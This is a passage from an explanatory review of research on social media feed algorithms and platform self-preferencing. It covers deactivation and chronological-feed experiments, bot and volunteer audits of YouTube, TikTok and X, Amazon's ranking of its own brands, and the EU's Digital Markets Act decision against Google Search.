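The trap weakens the argument from revealed preference even for people with perfect self-control. Someone who joins Instagram so as not to miss invitations has made a sensible choice, but may still be worse off than before Instagram existed. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed could not leave people worse off on average than having no app, because they could always stay away. That holds only if staying away does not itself make people worse off. If non-users lose touch with their friends,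 a platform can gain users by making life harder for non-users, without improving anything for its users. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple does something similar when iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which some teenagers find embarrassing.

Time limits don't solve this problem, because someone who cuts down alone misses out. People have to act together. Allcott and colleagues give the example of Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed.

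There are several reasons to be cautious about the amounts. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users in the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would still rather live in a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers also said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, but the company that supplied the participants had on average registered only about 7% of undergraduates. Students still put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more.

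Students' answers to a direct survey question also only partly matched the money amounts. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% would pay to remove it from their campus for four weeks. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, but only 46% would pay to remove it. A month without an app is a smaller commitment than a world without it, which might explain the TikTok figures but not the Instagram ones. Individual students' answers to the two questions were highly correlated, so the study is better evidence that many users feel trapped than of how many do.

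To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use, the researchers also ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can ignore without missing out socially. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

### The algorithm, the phone, friends and content

None of these experiments changed how a feed ranks its posts. Phone Dashboard's limits applied to whole apps, so the 22 minutes a day that people cut could have come from a ranked feed, a friend's messages or a search for a recipe. Deactivating Instagram removes friends' photographs and notifications as well as recommendations. The collective trap could exist on a platform that showed every post in chronological order, because students' fear of missing out was about their friends.

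Facebook's early history shows that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. According to research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that Allcott and colleagues cite, students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived at their colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a feed algorithm can't have been the cause. Today's ranked feeds might make the effect larger or smaller.

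Time spent doesn't distinguish a harmful feature from an enjoyable one either. Allcott and colleagues propose looking at what people choose in advance. Users will want to allow themselves more time on an app in future if a feature makes it more entertaining, but they will want to restrict a feature that worsens their self-control problems, even if they use it whenever it is there. A platform could test autoplay this way by asking users each evening whether they want it on the next day, and comparing their answers with how long they watch when it is on.

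## Experiments and audits that test the ranking algorithm itself

To measure a ranking algorithm's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it. They usually compare the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts the person follows, newest first. Both feeds reflect the person's choice of accounts, so the differences between them come mainly from the algorithm.

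### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

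Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the tweets were political, they wanted the ranked ones less than the newest, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. A newest-first feed is also a weak baseline, because all it uses about users' interests is which accounts they follow, while the ranking used far more data about each user.

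The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also left readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and happier, by 0.12. Some participants may have enjoyed the angry political tweets more than they were willing to admit in a survey. Such under-reporting is one reason economists have usually trusted behaviour over stated preferences.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets they had collected. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's, and they left readers happier.

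The feed users asked for was also less partisan, but only because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users who got this feed might therefore see even less that challenged them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

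Milli and colleagues had about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas a real platform could choose from thousands. But the researchers knew each user's answer, which a platform would have to predict. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between users' values and their feeds in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected feeds from 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, used a language model to label the values that each post expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values the users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm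 promoted from among those posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched their values less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans when the researchers repeated the study.

The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. In 2023 Twitter weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so its ranking could have treated arguments as strong evidence of interest. This fits Nikita Bier's later admission that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait. However, the evidence is thin, because only 149 people supplied the data on likes,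 reposts and replies, and replies made up less than 7% of their 961 actions. Epstein and colleagues say that an experiment is still needed to test the explanation.

### Turning the algorithm off

Researchers can compare feeds to see what an algorithm selects, and replace people's feeds to see how the selection affects their behaviour. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that this substantially reduced the time they spent on both platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) puts the average fall over three months at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years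 from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

Ranking therefore holds people's attention, but a fall in time spent doesn't show whether they are better off. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people can spend less time on a feed because it has become less moreish or because it has become less useful.

These experiments also changed more than the weight on engagement, because a chronological feed largely drops the terms that the platforms normally use to push down clickbait and misinformation. In the 2020 experiment, users of the chronological feed saw 70% more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram.

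For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They paid 4,965 Americans on X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed lowered it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

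The lack of an effect on well-being is weak evidence that the ranking is harmless. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, even leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state only slightly, so changing the order of posts would probably have a smaller effect. An experiment with 5,000 people could easily miss an effect that small.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that people new to the algorithm began following political accounts it promoted, and kept following them after going back to the chronological feed. A long-time user's chronological feed is therefore still shaped by past recommendations. Comparisons like the one by Milli and colleagues may understate the algorithm's influence because they treat the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice.

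### Replacing the algorithm with a different one

Researchers can also test new rankings without a platform's permission. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts before a feed reaches the screen. They used it on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024, with 9,386 people. Participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives intended to make political content more constructive.

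On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties a little, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Both added material from accounts that users did not follow, which the researchers suggest may have displaced posts users valued. A third alternative, which promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, reduced hostility without a significant decline in users' experience.

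The alternative rankings reduced active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had tuned their feeds to hold attention. But use rose by 19 seconds a day on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not getting as much of these people's time as it could have. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always face a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones.

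### Surveys, controls and quality ratings

A platform that wants to rely less on engagement needs other signals to rank by. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and on leaked and published company experiments. They recommend wider use of survey answers and better measures of quality alongside engagement.

Platforms can survey a small random sample of users about whether a particular post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add those predictions to the scoring formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

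The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounted for about 4% of the variation. The wording of a survey also affects its results. People mostly give 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option. Former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the company chose the question to justify demotions it already wanted to make.

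Asking people about the platform as a whole is less useful for comparing rankings, because their answers barely change from one ranking to another. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to see whether its "meaningful social interactions" ranking had improved their general well-being, as Mark Zuckerberg had said it would. It found no difference between those who had the ranking and those who had spent six months without it. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them and nothing for the rest.

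**Controls.** Users can also tell a platform directly what they want, by muting a word or pressing "see less". On most platforms, only a few percent of people use any control other than following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Some platforms have increased the use of controls, in one case tenfold, by prompting people or placing a button on every post.

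Milli and colleagues cite several studies in which users struggled to make their recommendations match what they said they wanted, even with controls available. Platforms may give little weight to the feedback users provide through these controls, and they have a reason to be careful with it, because some people report or block posts to reduce the author's reach.

The signal from dismissed posts can still be useful if a company generalises from it. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner, and used the predictions in its ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. This kind of ranking also helps people who never use the button. That partly answers the worry raised by Shirali's model, in which only users who plan ahead can retrain a feed.

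Some platforms rate the quality of each item, regardless of who is viewing it. Google pays people to rate search results, and YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist. These ratings are useful because popular posts are often poor. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality. However, the company has to decide what counts as quality. Some platforms reduce this problem by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments popular with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments popular with one side.

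*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on a large video recommender, in which Facebook demoted videos with borderline nudity for users who consistently saw a lot of them. These users saw less of this material, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

Bhagat and colleagues use a model to explain why a feed might show people too much of one thing. In the model, users' tastes drift slightly towards whatever they see and like. The recommender detects the drift and shows more of the same, which moves their tastes again. This cycle never settles down by itself, so even a mild initial interest can end up filling the feed.

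If something similar was happening on Facebook, the ranking had narrowed some people's feeds so much that they were losing interest, and showing them less of what they clicked on was better for the company too. The result is encouraging because the company gave up nothing. But Facebook also measured success by engagement, so the 2% doesn't show that users were happier. A rule that made users better off but reduced engagement by 2% would be a harder test of Facebook's priorities.

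### Short tests and long-run profit

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a longer test reversed the result.

When YouTube and Facebook each changed how their rankings treated quality, a decision based on the first few weeks would have favoured lower-quality content. YouTube demoted videos that it considered trashy or sensationalist. Total viewing was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by the third month it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

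Suppose, for example, that a change makes people watch 2% more each day but raises the share who quit the platform each month from 1% to 1.2%. For almost ten months, the platform's daily viewing will be higher than it would have been without the change, and after that it will be lower. Total viewing since the launch will fall below what it would have been only after about 20 months. A two-week test would easily detect the extra viewing but would probably miss the extra departures.

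An algorithm's learning can also make early results misleading. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest, but only for a random group of users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

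The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they were willing to watch. When people watched the reminders, the algorithm responded by recommending more videos like them. Luo and colleagues see this partly as an improvement, since the feed now matched people's tastes more closely, but the reminders failed to achieve the platform's stated aim. Any break reminder that appears as a post in the feed may have the same problem, because an engagement-based ranking will count watching the reminder as interest in its subject.

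Long-run profit and user welfare are aligned when people notice that a feed is bad for them and can leave. A company that looks far enough ahead will then avoid annoying or exhausting its users in order to keep them. A group with two decades' experience of working in and studying large platforms argued in Lawfare that this is why companies that want to last have to think about more than engagement.

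Companies may still choose the short-run measure. Cunningham wrote in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, even though ranking matters to the company mainly because it keeps users coming back. Long experiments are also expensive. A feed's formula can have hundreds of terms, and estimating how each one affects whether people stay would take many large experiments lasting months. A team that waited a year for each result would fall behind teams that launched changes every fortnight.

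Longer tests would not remove every conflict between a company and its users, because people may stay with a feed that makes them worse off. The students in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues kept using TikTok and Instagram while wishing that nobody on campus did. Their continued use would look like success in a test of any length. A longer test corrects a company's mistakes about what will keep its users, but it gives the company no reason to help users who will stay anyway.

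### What automated accounts and volunteers can show

Platforms publish few of their experiments, so outsiders often test feeds with bots. These automated accounts watch videos according to a fixed rule and record what the platform recommends next. Early bot studies of YouTube had mixed results. In one study reviewed in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022), a program started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses, followed the recommendations and arrived at conspiracy theories. Another study found that YouTube was recommending fewer conspiracy videos over time, but still offered more of them to anyone who started with one.

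Bots can overstate how much harmful content people are recommended. A bot that watches every conspiracy video to the end and skips everything else gives the algorithm a much clearer signal than a viewer who also likes football and cookery. But bots can also understate the problem. A new account has none of the history that a platform holds on a heavy user, and a bot that picks recommendations at random doesn't imitate a person in a low mood, who might choose the most upsetting one. The people most at risk are also rare, so a bot modelled on a typical viewer will miss them.

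Even a bot that behaved exactly like a person would not show what that person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to find this out using the browsing records of real Americans. They chose 125 viewing histories, most from people who watched far-right channels, and gave each history to four bots. All four watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

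On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The videos did not get more extreme the longer the bots followed recommendations. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with longer far-right histories.

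These results are evidence against the claim that YouTube's algorithm pushes ordinary viewers towards extremism, at least since the company changed it in 2019. They also suggest that a determined user can change what the sidebar recommends fairly quickly. But the real viewers had chosen their videos with YouTube's recommendations in front of them, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The bot that copied them therefore doesn't show what people would watch if the recommender had never existed. The political slant that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured also doesn't show whether viewers stayed longer than they wanted to, since a feed could moderate someone's politics and still keep them up late.

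Other auditors compare a bot's feed with a predicted one. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) estimates which videos TikTok would have recommended based only on public counts such as views, likes and shares, and compares them with the videos the bots received. This helps separate the algorithm's selection from the videos' popularity. The estimate can't fully reproduce engagement ranking, because TikTok also uses private data such as how long each person watches.

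Audits that use volunteers' own feeds avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues took this approach, as did *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023). But it is hard to find enough volunteers of each kind. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated that Twitter's algorithm amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them, but with only 51 such users, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. People who install a researcher's browser extension may also differ from those who don't, and teenagers in distress are unlikely to sign up.

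Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, has studied what TikTok would show a child. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises two of its studies. In some cases, after a child's account came across a few sad videos, TikTok was showing it a stream of depressive ones within an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its content rules and user tools. The European Commission has since reached a similar preliminary view of the risk.

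A few test accounts can show that TikTok's safeguards can fail, but not how often. A company that caters to children should still want to know about every such failure. A child who watches one sad video among many funny ones gives the algorithm a weaker signal than a test account that keeps returning to the same theme. A depressed teenager may give a stronger signal, and for months rather than an hour. To find out how many children end up with feeds like those of the test accounts, researchers would need viewing histories from a representative sample of children and a record of the videos they were offered but skipped, both of which TikTok already holds.

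## Measurements of platforms favouring their own and paid-for products

Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, but a list of products has no such neutral order. Amazon may list its own batteries first because it earns more from them or because customers like them. Outsiders see only the order, not the match values and margins behind it, so they can't tell whether λ, the weight on margin in the economic models, is above zero.

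Most studies compare Amazon's products with others that look equally good. If two packs of batteries have the same price, star rating and delivery time, and Amazon's pack appears four places higher, the researchers attribute the difference to the brand. Part of the gap may come from something they can't observe, such as fewer returns. The method can also understate favouritism. A product that Amazon has promoted for years will have sold more and collected more reviews, so researchers who compare it only with products that have as many reviews count the effects of past promotion as merit.

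### Amazon's own brands in search results

In October 2021 the news organisation The Markup published *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products*, an investigation by Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin. They analysed 3,492 popular searches and found that Amazon's brands and products exclusive to its site made up 5.8% of the results but took the top spot 19.5% of the time. Amazon replied that it did not favour its own brands in search results. Shoppers see the listings Amazon labels as coming from its brands in the same list as the search results, but Amazon said it regarded them as separate promotional placements.

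In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) had 184 frequent Amazon customers in the US install a browser extension that recorded their search results, capturing 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Position mattered a lot, because shoppers never went past the first page in 72% of searches, and only about half of the products on a full page came into view.

In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products had an average position of 33 and other products an average of 43. But Amazon's products were also cheaper, averaging about $26 against $38, and had more than twice as many ratings. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how many places a product gained from being Amazon's own, controlling for such differences. For comparison, they also estimated how many places sponsored products gained.

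| Comparison | Places gained by Amazon's brands | Places gained by sponsored products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in the same search | 6.2 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Also allowing for price, ratings, delivery, stock and relevance | 3.8 | 6.6 | 59% |
| The same, but only in searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 | 35% |

Lower prices, better ratings and other visible features thus explain more than a third of the raw advantage. Farronato and colleagues estimate that the remaining advantage is 30% to 60% as large as the prominence given to sponsored products. Brand fame alone doesn't seem to explain it, because well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers gained less than one place. However, the researchers had no data on how often people clicked on or bought each product, which might justify the higher positions.

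Their data also suggest that payment affects search results more than Amazon's ownership of a product does. In searches that returned an Amazon brand, other companies' sponsored listings outnumbered Amazon's own products by more than four to one, and each sponsored listing moved up more places than an Amazon product did.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran automated searches for 100 common terms every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites, from late June 2023 to March 2024. He kept the first three pages of results each time, which gave him over 8 million usable listings. On average, Amazon's own products ranked about 24 places higher than others with similar prices, ratings and eligibility for Prime delivery.

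Waldfogel's estimate of a 24-place advantage isn't directly comparable with the browser study's estimate of about four. His lists had about 150 products each, roughly twice as many as the average search in the browser study. He also adjusted for fewer differences between products, leaving out delivery speed, stock and how well each product matched the search term.

Waldfogel then calculated the same figure for 142 other brands that appeared often. Amazon's advantage was among the largest, but Sony, Kleenex and Duracell also ranked much higher than expected from their prices and ratings. Amazon doesn't own those brands, so a large advantage can arise without self-preferencing.

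### The fall in Amazon's advantage in late 2023

Changes over time are more informative. A brand's appeal usually shifts slowly, so a sudden change in its position suggests that the platform is treating it differently. Amazon's products had an advantage of about 30 places until the end of October 2023. The advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there until the data ended in March 2024. Other major brands kept their positions.

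The fall came about two months after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, a law that sets special rules for the largest platforms. The act forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and Amazon had until March 2024 to comply. The timing makes regulation a plausible cause.

But the advantage shrank just as much outside the EU. Amazon may have changed a single worldwide system, or it may have been responding to an American lawsuit filed the same September. Waldfogel had no group of countries clearly unaffected by the new rules, so he could not tell these explanations apart.

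Most of the fall in rank also came from a change in which Amazon products appeared. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, it lost only about two places. Amazon's share of all listings fell by about a third. The Wall Street Journal had reported in August 2023 that Amazon was dropping dozens of its own brands, so the company may have changed its range as well as its ranking. Even a deliberate demotion wouldn't prove the old ranking was biased, because a company under investigation might rank its own products lower than they deserve.

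In a March 2024 compliance report quoted by Waldfogel, Amazon stated that its ranking uses objective inputs, weighs them neutrally and takes no account of whether a product is Amazon's own. Even if this is true, Amazon's brands could still have an advantage. If the ranking rewards past sales, products that Amazon once promoted will keep some of the benefit of that promotion.

### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

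These measurements don't show whether shoppers lose anything. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested this by removing Amazon's brands from people's screens. They recruited frequent Amazon customers through Facebook adverts in 2023, and 1,549 of them completed shopping tasks, choosing products from categories such as batteries, toilet paper and pain relievers. To encourage serious choices, the researchers bought one in three participants a product from that person's list and gave them whatever was left of $50.

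The browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one random group, hid the same number of randomly chosen products from another, and changed nothing for the rest. Amazon's products made up 9% of the products people chose in the unchanged group and 2% in the group with Amazon's brands hidden. The second share was 2% rather than zero because a few people still found Amazon's products through routes such as past orders.

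People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and Prime eligibility. The main difference was that the products they chose had far fewer ratings, about 19,000 on average against 28,000. They also turned to major brands slightly more often than those brands' market share would predict. They did not spend longer searching, and they did not visit other online shops more over the next eight weeks. Among the 158 people who received a product and later rated it, satisfaction was about the same with and without Amazon's brands, although the group was too small to rule out a modest difference.

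Amazon's brands therefore seem easy to replace, though some shoppers may still prefer one of two products that look alike on a page. Farronato and colleagues used shoppers' choices to estimate how much people valued price, ratings, delivery, brand and a high position on the page.

The experiment helped the researchers separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality. When the extension hid some products, those below moved up regardless of their merits. A product that Amazon had placed eighth might appear fifth, and the researchers could see how much more often people chose it. They concluded that about half of the link between rank and popularity came from the position itself, and the other half from differences in quality that Amazon's ranking captured but they could not observe.

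The researchers then simulated several changes and calculated their effect on consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what they pay. Before the changes, the surplus averaged $3.22 per search.

| Simulated change | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.5% |
| Remove Amazon's brands, with other prices held fixed | −4.9% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.2% |
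| Move Amazon's brands down four places | −0.33% |

Removing Amazon's brands would cost shoppers about 18 cents per search. Most of this loss comes from having fewer good products to choose from, and only about a tenth comes from rivals raising their prices. The loss is larger than it would be if products were removed at random, because shoppers valued Amazon's brands more than the average alternative. It is largest for acid reducers and batteries and smallest for moisturisers and umbrellas.

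The 5.5% figure measures the value of having Amazon's brands on the site at all. The last row of the table is a better test of self-preferencing. In this study, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than similar-looking products, so Farronato and colleagues moved them down by four. If the ranking had been harming shoppers, this should have raised consumer surplus, but it fell by about one cent per search. They also tried moving the brands down by two places, the advantage that remained after they accounted for quality inferred from people's choices, and surplus again fell slightly.

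Differences in taste explain the result. On average, participants said they would pay $1.75 less for an Amazon product than for an otherwise identical one costing $25. But some people prefer Amazon's brands, especially people who have bought them before, and they have to search less when those brands rank high. In the model, their loss from the lower ranking was slightly larger than everyone else's gain. The simulation moved the brands down for every shopper, and moving them down only for people who don't like them might have helped.

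The study covered cheap household goods with plenty of good substitutes, so a shopper steered to a second-best product could not lose much. Steering could harm shoppers more where products differ greatly or quality is hard to judge. Only prices could change in the model, so it left out sellers who might stop selling, or never launch a better product, because they expect Amazon to rank its own higher. The researchers also had to assume how sensitive shoppers are to price, and they based that figure on surveys of sellers' profit margins. One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

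### The US government's case against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Waldfogel reports that the agency claims Amazon's search results favour its own products over others that Amazon knows are better. The agency also alleges that Amazon knowingly filled its results with irrelevant adverts, which staff called "defects", because they were so profitable. Amazon denies breaking the law.

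The claim about what Amazon knew concerns the main gap in the academic studies, which is that outside researchers lack the company's data on clicks, purchases and returns. A court can order Amazon to produce that data. If Amazon's own tests showed that customers preferred a rival's product and the company still ranked its own first, that would be much stronger evidence than an unexplained gap of four places. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2024 and later set a trial for February 2027, so the allegations remain unproven.

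The wider case is mainly about other claims, including that Amazon stops sellers from charging lower prices elsewhere and overcharges them for its services. Amazon could therefore lose without the court finding that its ranking of its own brands broke the law. Those brands are also a small part of its business, making up only 2.5% of past purchases by the shoppers in the 2025 experiment.

### The European decision against Google Search

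On 23 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Google Search had breached Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the ban on favouring one's own products that also applies to Amazon. The article covers how a search engine finds and indexes pages as well as how it ranks them, and requires the terms of the ranking to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

The EU search decision on Google covers nine services, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). Six help people find something to buy or visit: product listings, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three are translation, sports results and games.

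The Commission had to decide when a box on the results page is a separate service rather than part of the search engine. It reasoned that a search engine helps people find information on websites in general, so a box is a separate service if it lets users filter and compare offers to buy, or do something unrelated to searching, such as play solitaire. A box also counts as separate if Google fills it from a selected group of suppliers. For example, Google's sports panel relies mostly on data licensed from particular companies, while rival sports sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe appear among the ordinary results.

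Google gave its own services more prominence than similar services from other companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It put them in better positions, including at the top of the page, and displayed them with enhanced visuals and filters. This favouritism is easier to establish than Amazon's because, by the Commission's account, rival services could not get the same treatment however good they were. On Amazon, an outside seller's batteries can in principle reach the top of the list by being better or cheaper.

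The investigators could therefore examine how Google displayed its own services and those of other companies without estimating how many places each service deserved. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the text of the decision, records that they also sent Google four requests for information and reviewed its compliance reports for 2024 and 2025. Other companies in the market gave their views. Rijo reports that the Commission held it did not have to show that the favouritism had harmed anyone. The decision is good evidence that Google treated its own services differently, but it does not measure any harm to the people searching.

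The Commission fined Google €460 million for the search breach, which it dated to March 2024. The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while the act allows fines of up to 10%. The Commission also fined Google €430 million over its app store. It ordered Google to change its results page, which may matter more than the fines. Google had 60 days to start treating other companies' services fairly, or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

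The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above many of its results. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and the Commission said it would continue discussing these with the company.

### How Google changed its European results

Google rejected the decision the day it came out and said it was considering an appeal. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that the company would have to remove features that Europeans love, such as instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants (PPC Land, 2026). The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner had disputed a similar claim the year before, arguing that the act did not force Google to remove direct links to hotels or flights and that doing so was the company's own choice. The July decision ordered equal treatment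 and did not require Google to delete any feature.

On 8 September Google introduced a new layout for Europe. Foo's Reuters report *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* says that one specialised search service, such as Booking or Expedia, appears at the top of the page, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants, without live prices. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* describes separate units for comparison services and for the companies that supply the product directly. Google's algorithm still decides which of them come first.

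Google called this the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. It had tested the changes on millions of Europeans and reported that many were dissatisfied because they had to retype their searches. Those tests could show that people preferred the old page, but to show that the law caused the drop in quality, Google would also have to test a page that kept the live prices and let other companies supply them on equal terms.

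Google made similar complaints about earlier changes. It wrote in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that it had modified search in more than 20 ways, and that this had helped large travel sites but reduced traffic to hotels, airlines and small retailers. It later cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers in which 60% said they had to search for longer than before the act took effect. This is weak evidence, since few people can remember how long their searches used to take.

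The hotels' losses are better documented. Mirai, which provides booking technology to hotels, found that clicks fell by 30% and direct bookings by 36% in countries covered by the act, compared with other countries. These figures result from the design Google chose, so they don't show whether another way of complying would have avoided these losses. CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), a joint statement by rail, airline and hospitality groups, welcomed the July ruling but noted that it was still unclear how compliance would work in practice.

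In the new layout, Google no longer gives its own hotel service the best display, but travellers are more likely to end up on a booking site that has its own interest in favouring some hotels.

### Hotel rankings and commission

Booking sites earn a commission on each stay, and some give more visibility to hotels that pay a higher rate. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), the economist Raluca Ursu studied searches for which Expedia had put hotels in random order, so position did not reflect quality. People were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list had no effect on whether they booked. A biased ranking therefore works mainly by determining which hotels people look at.

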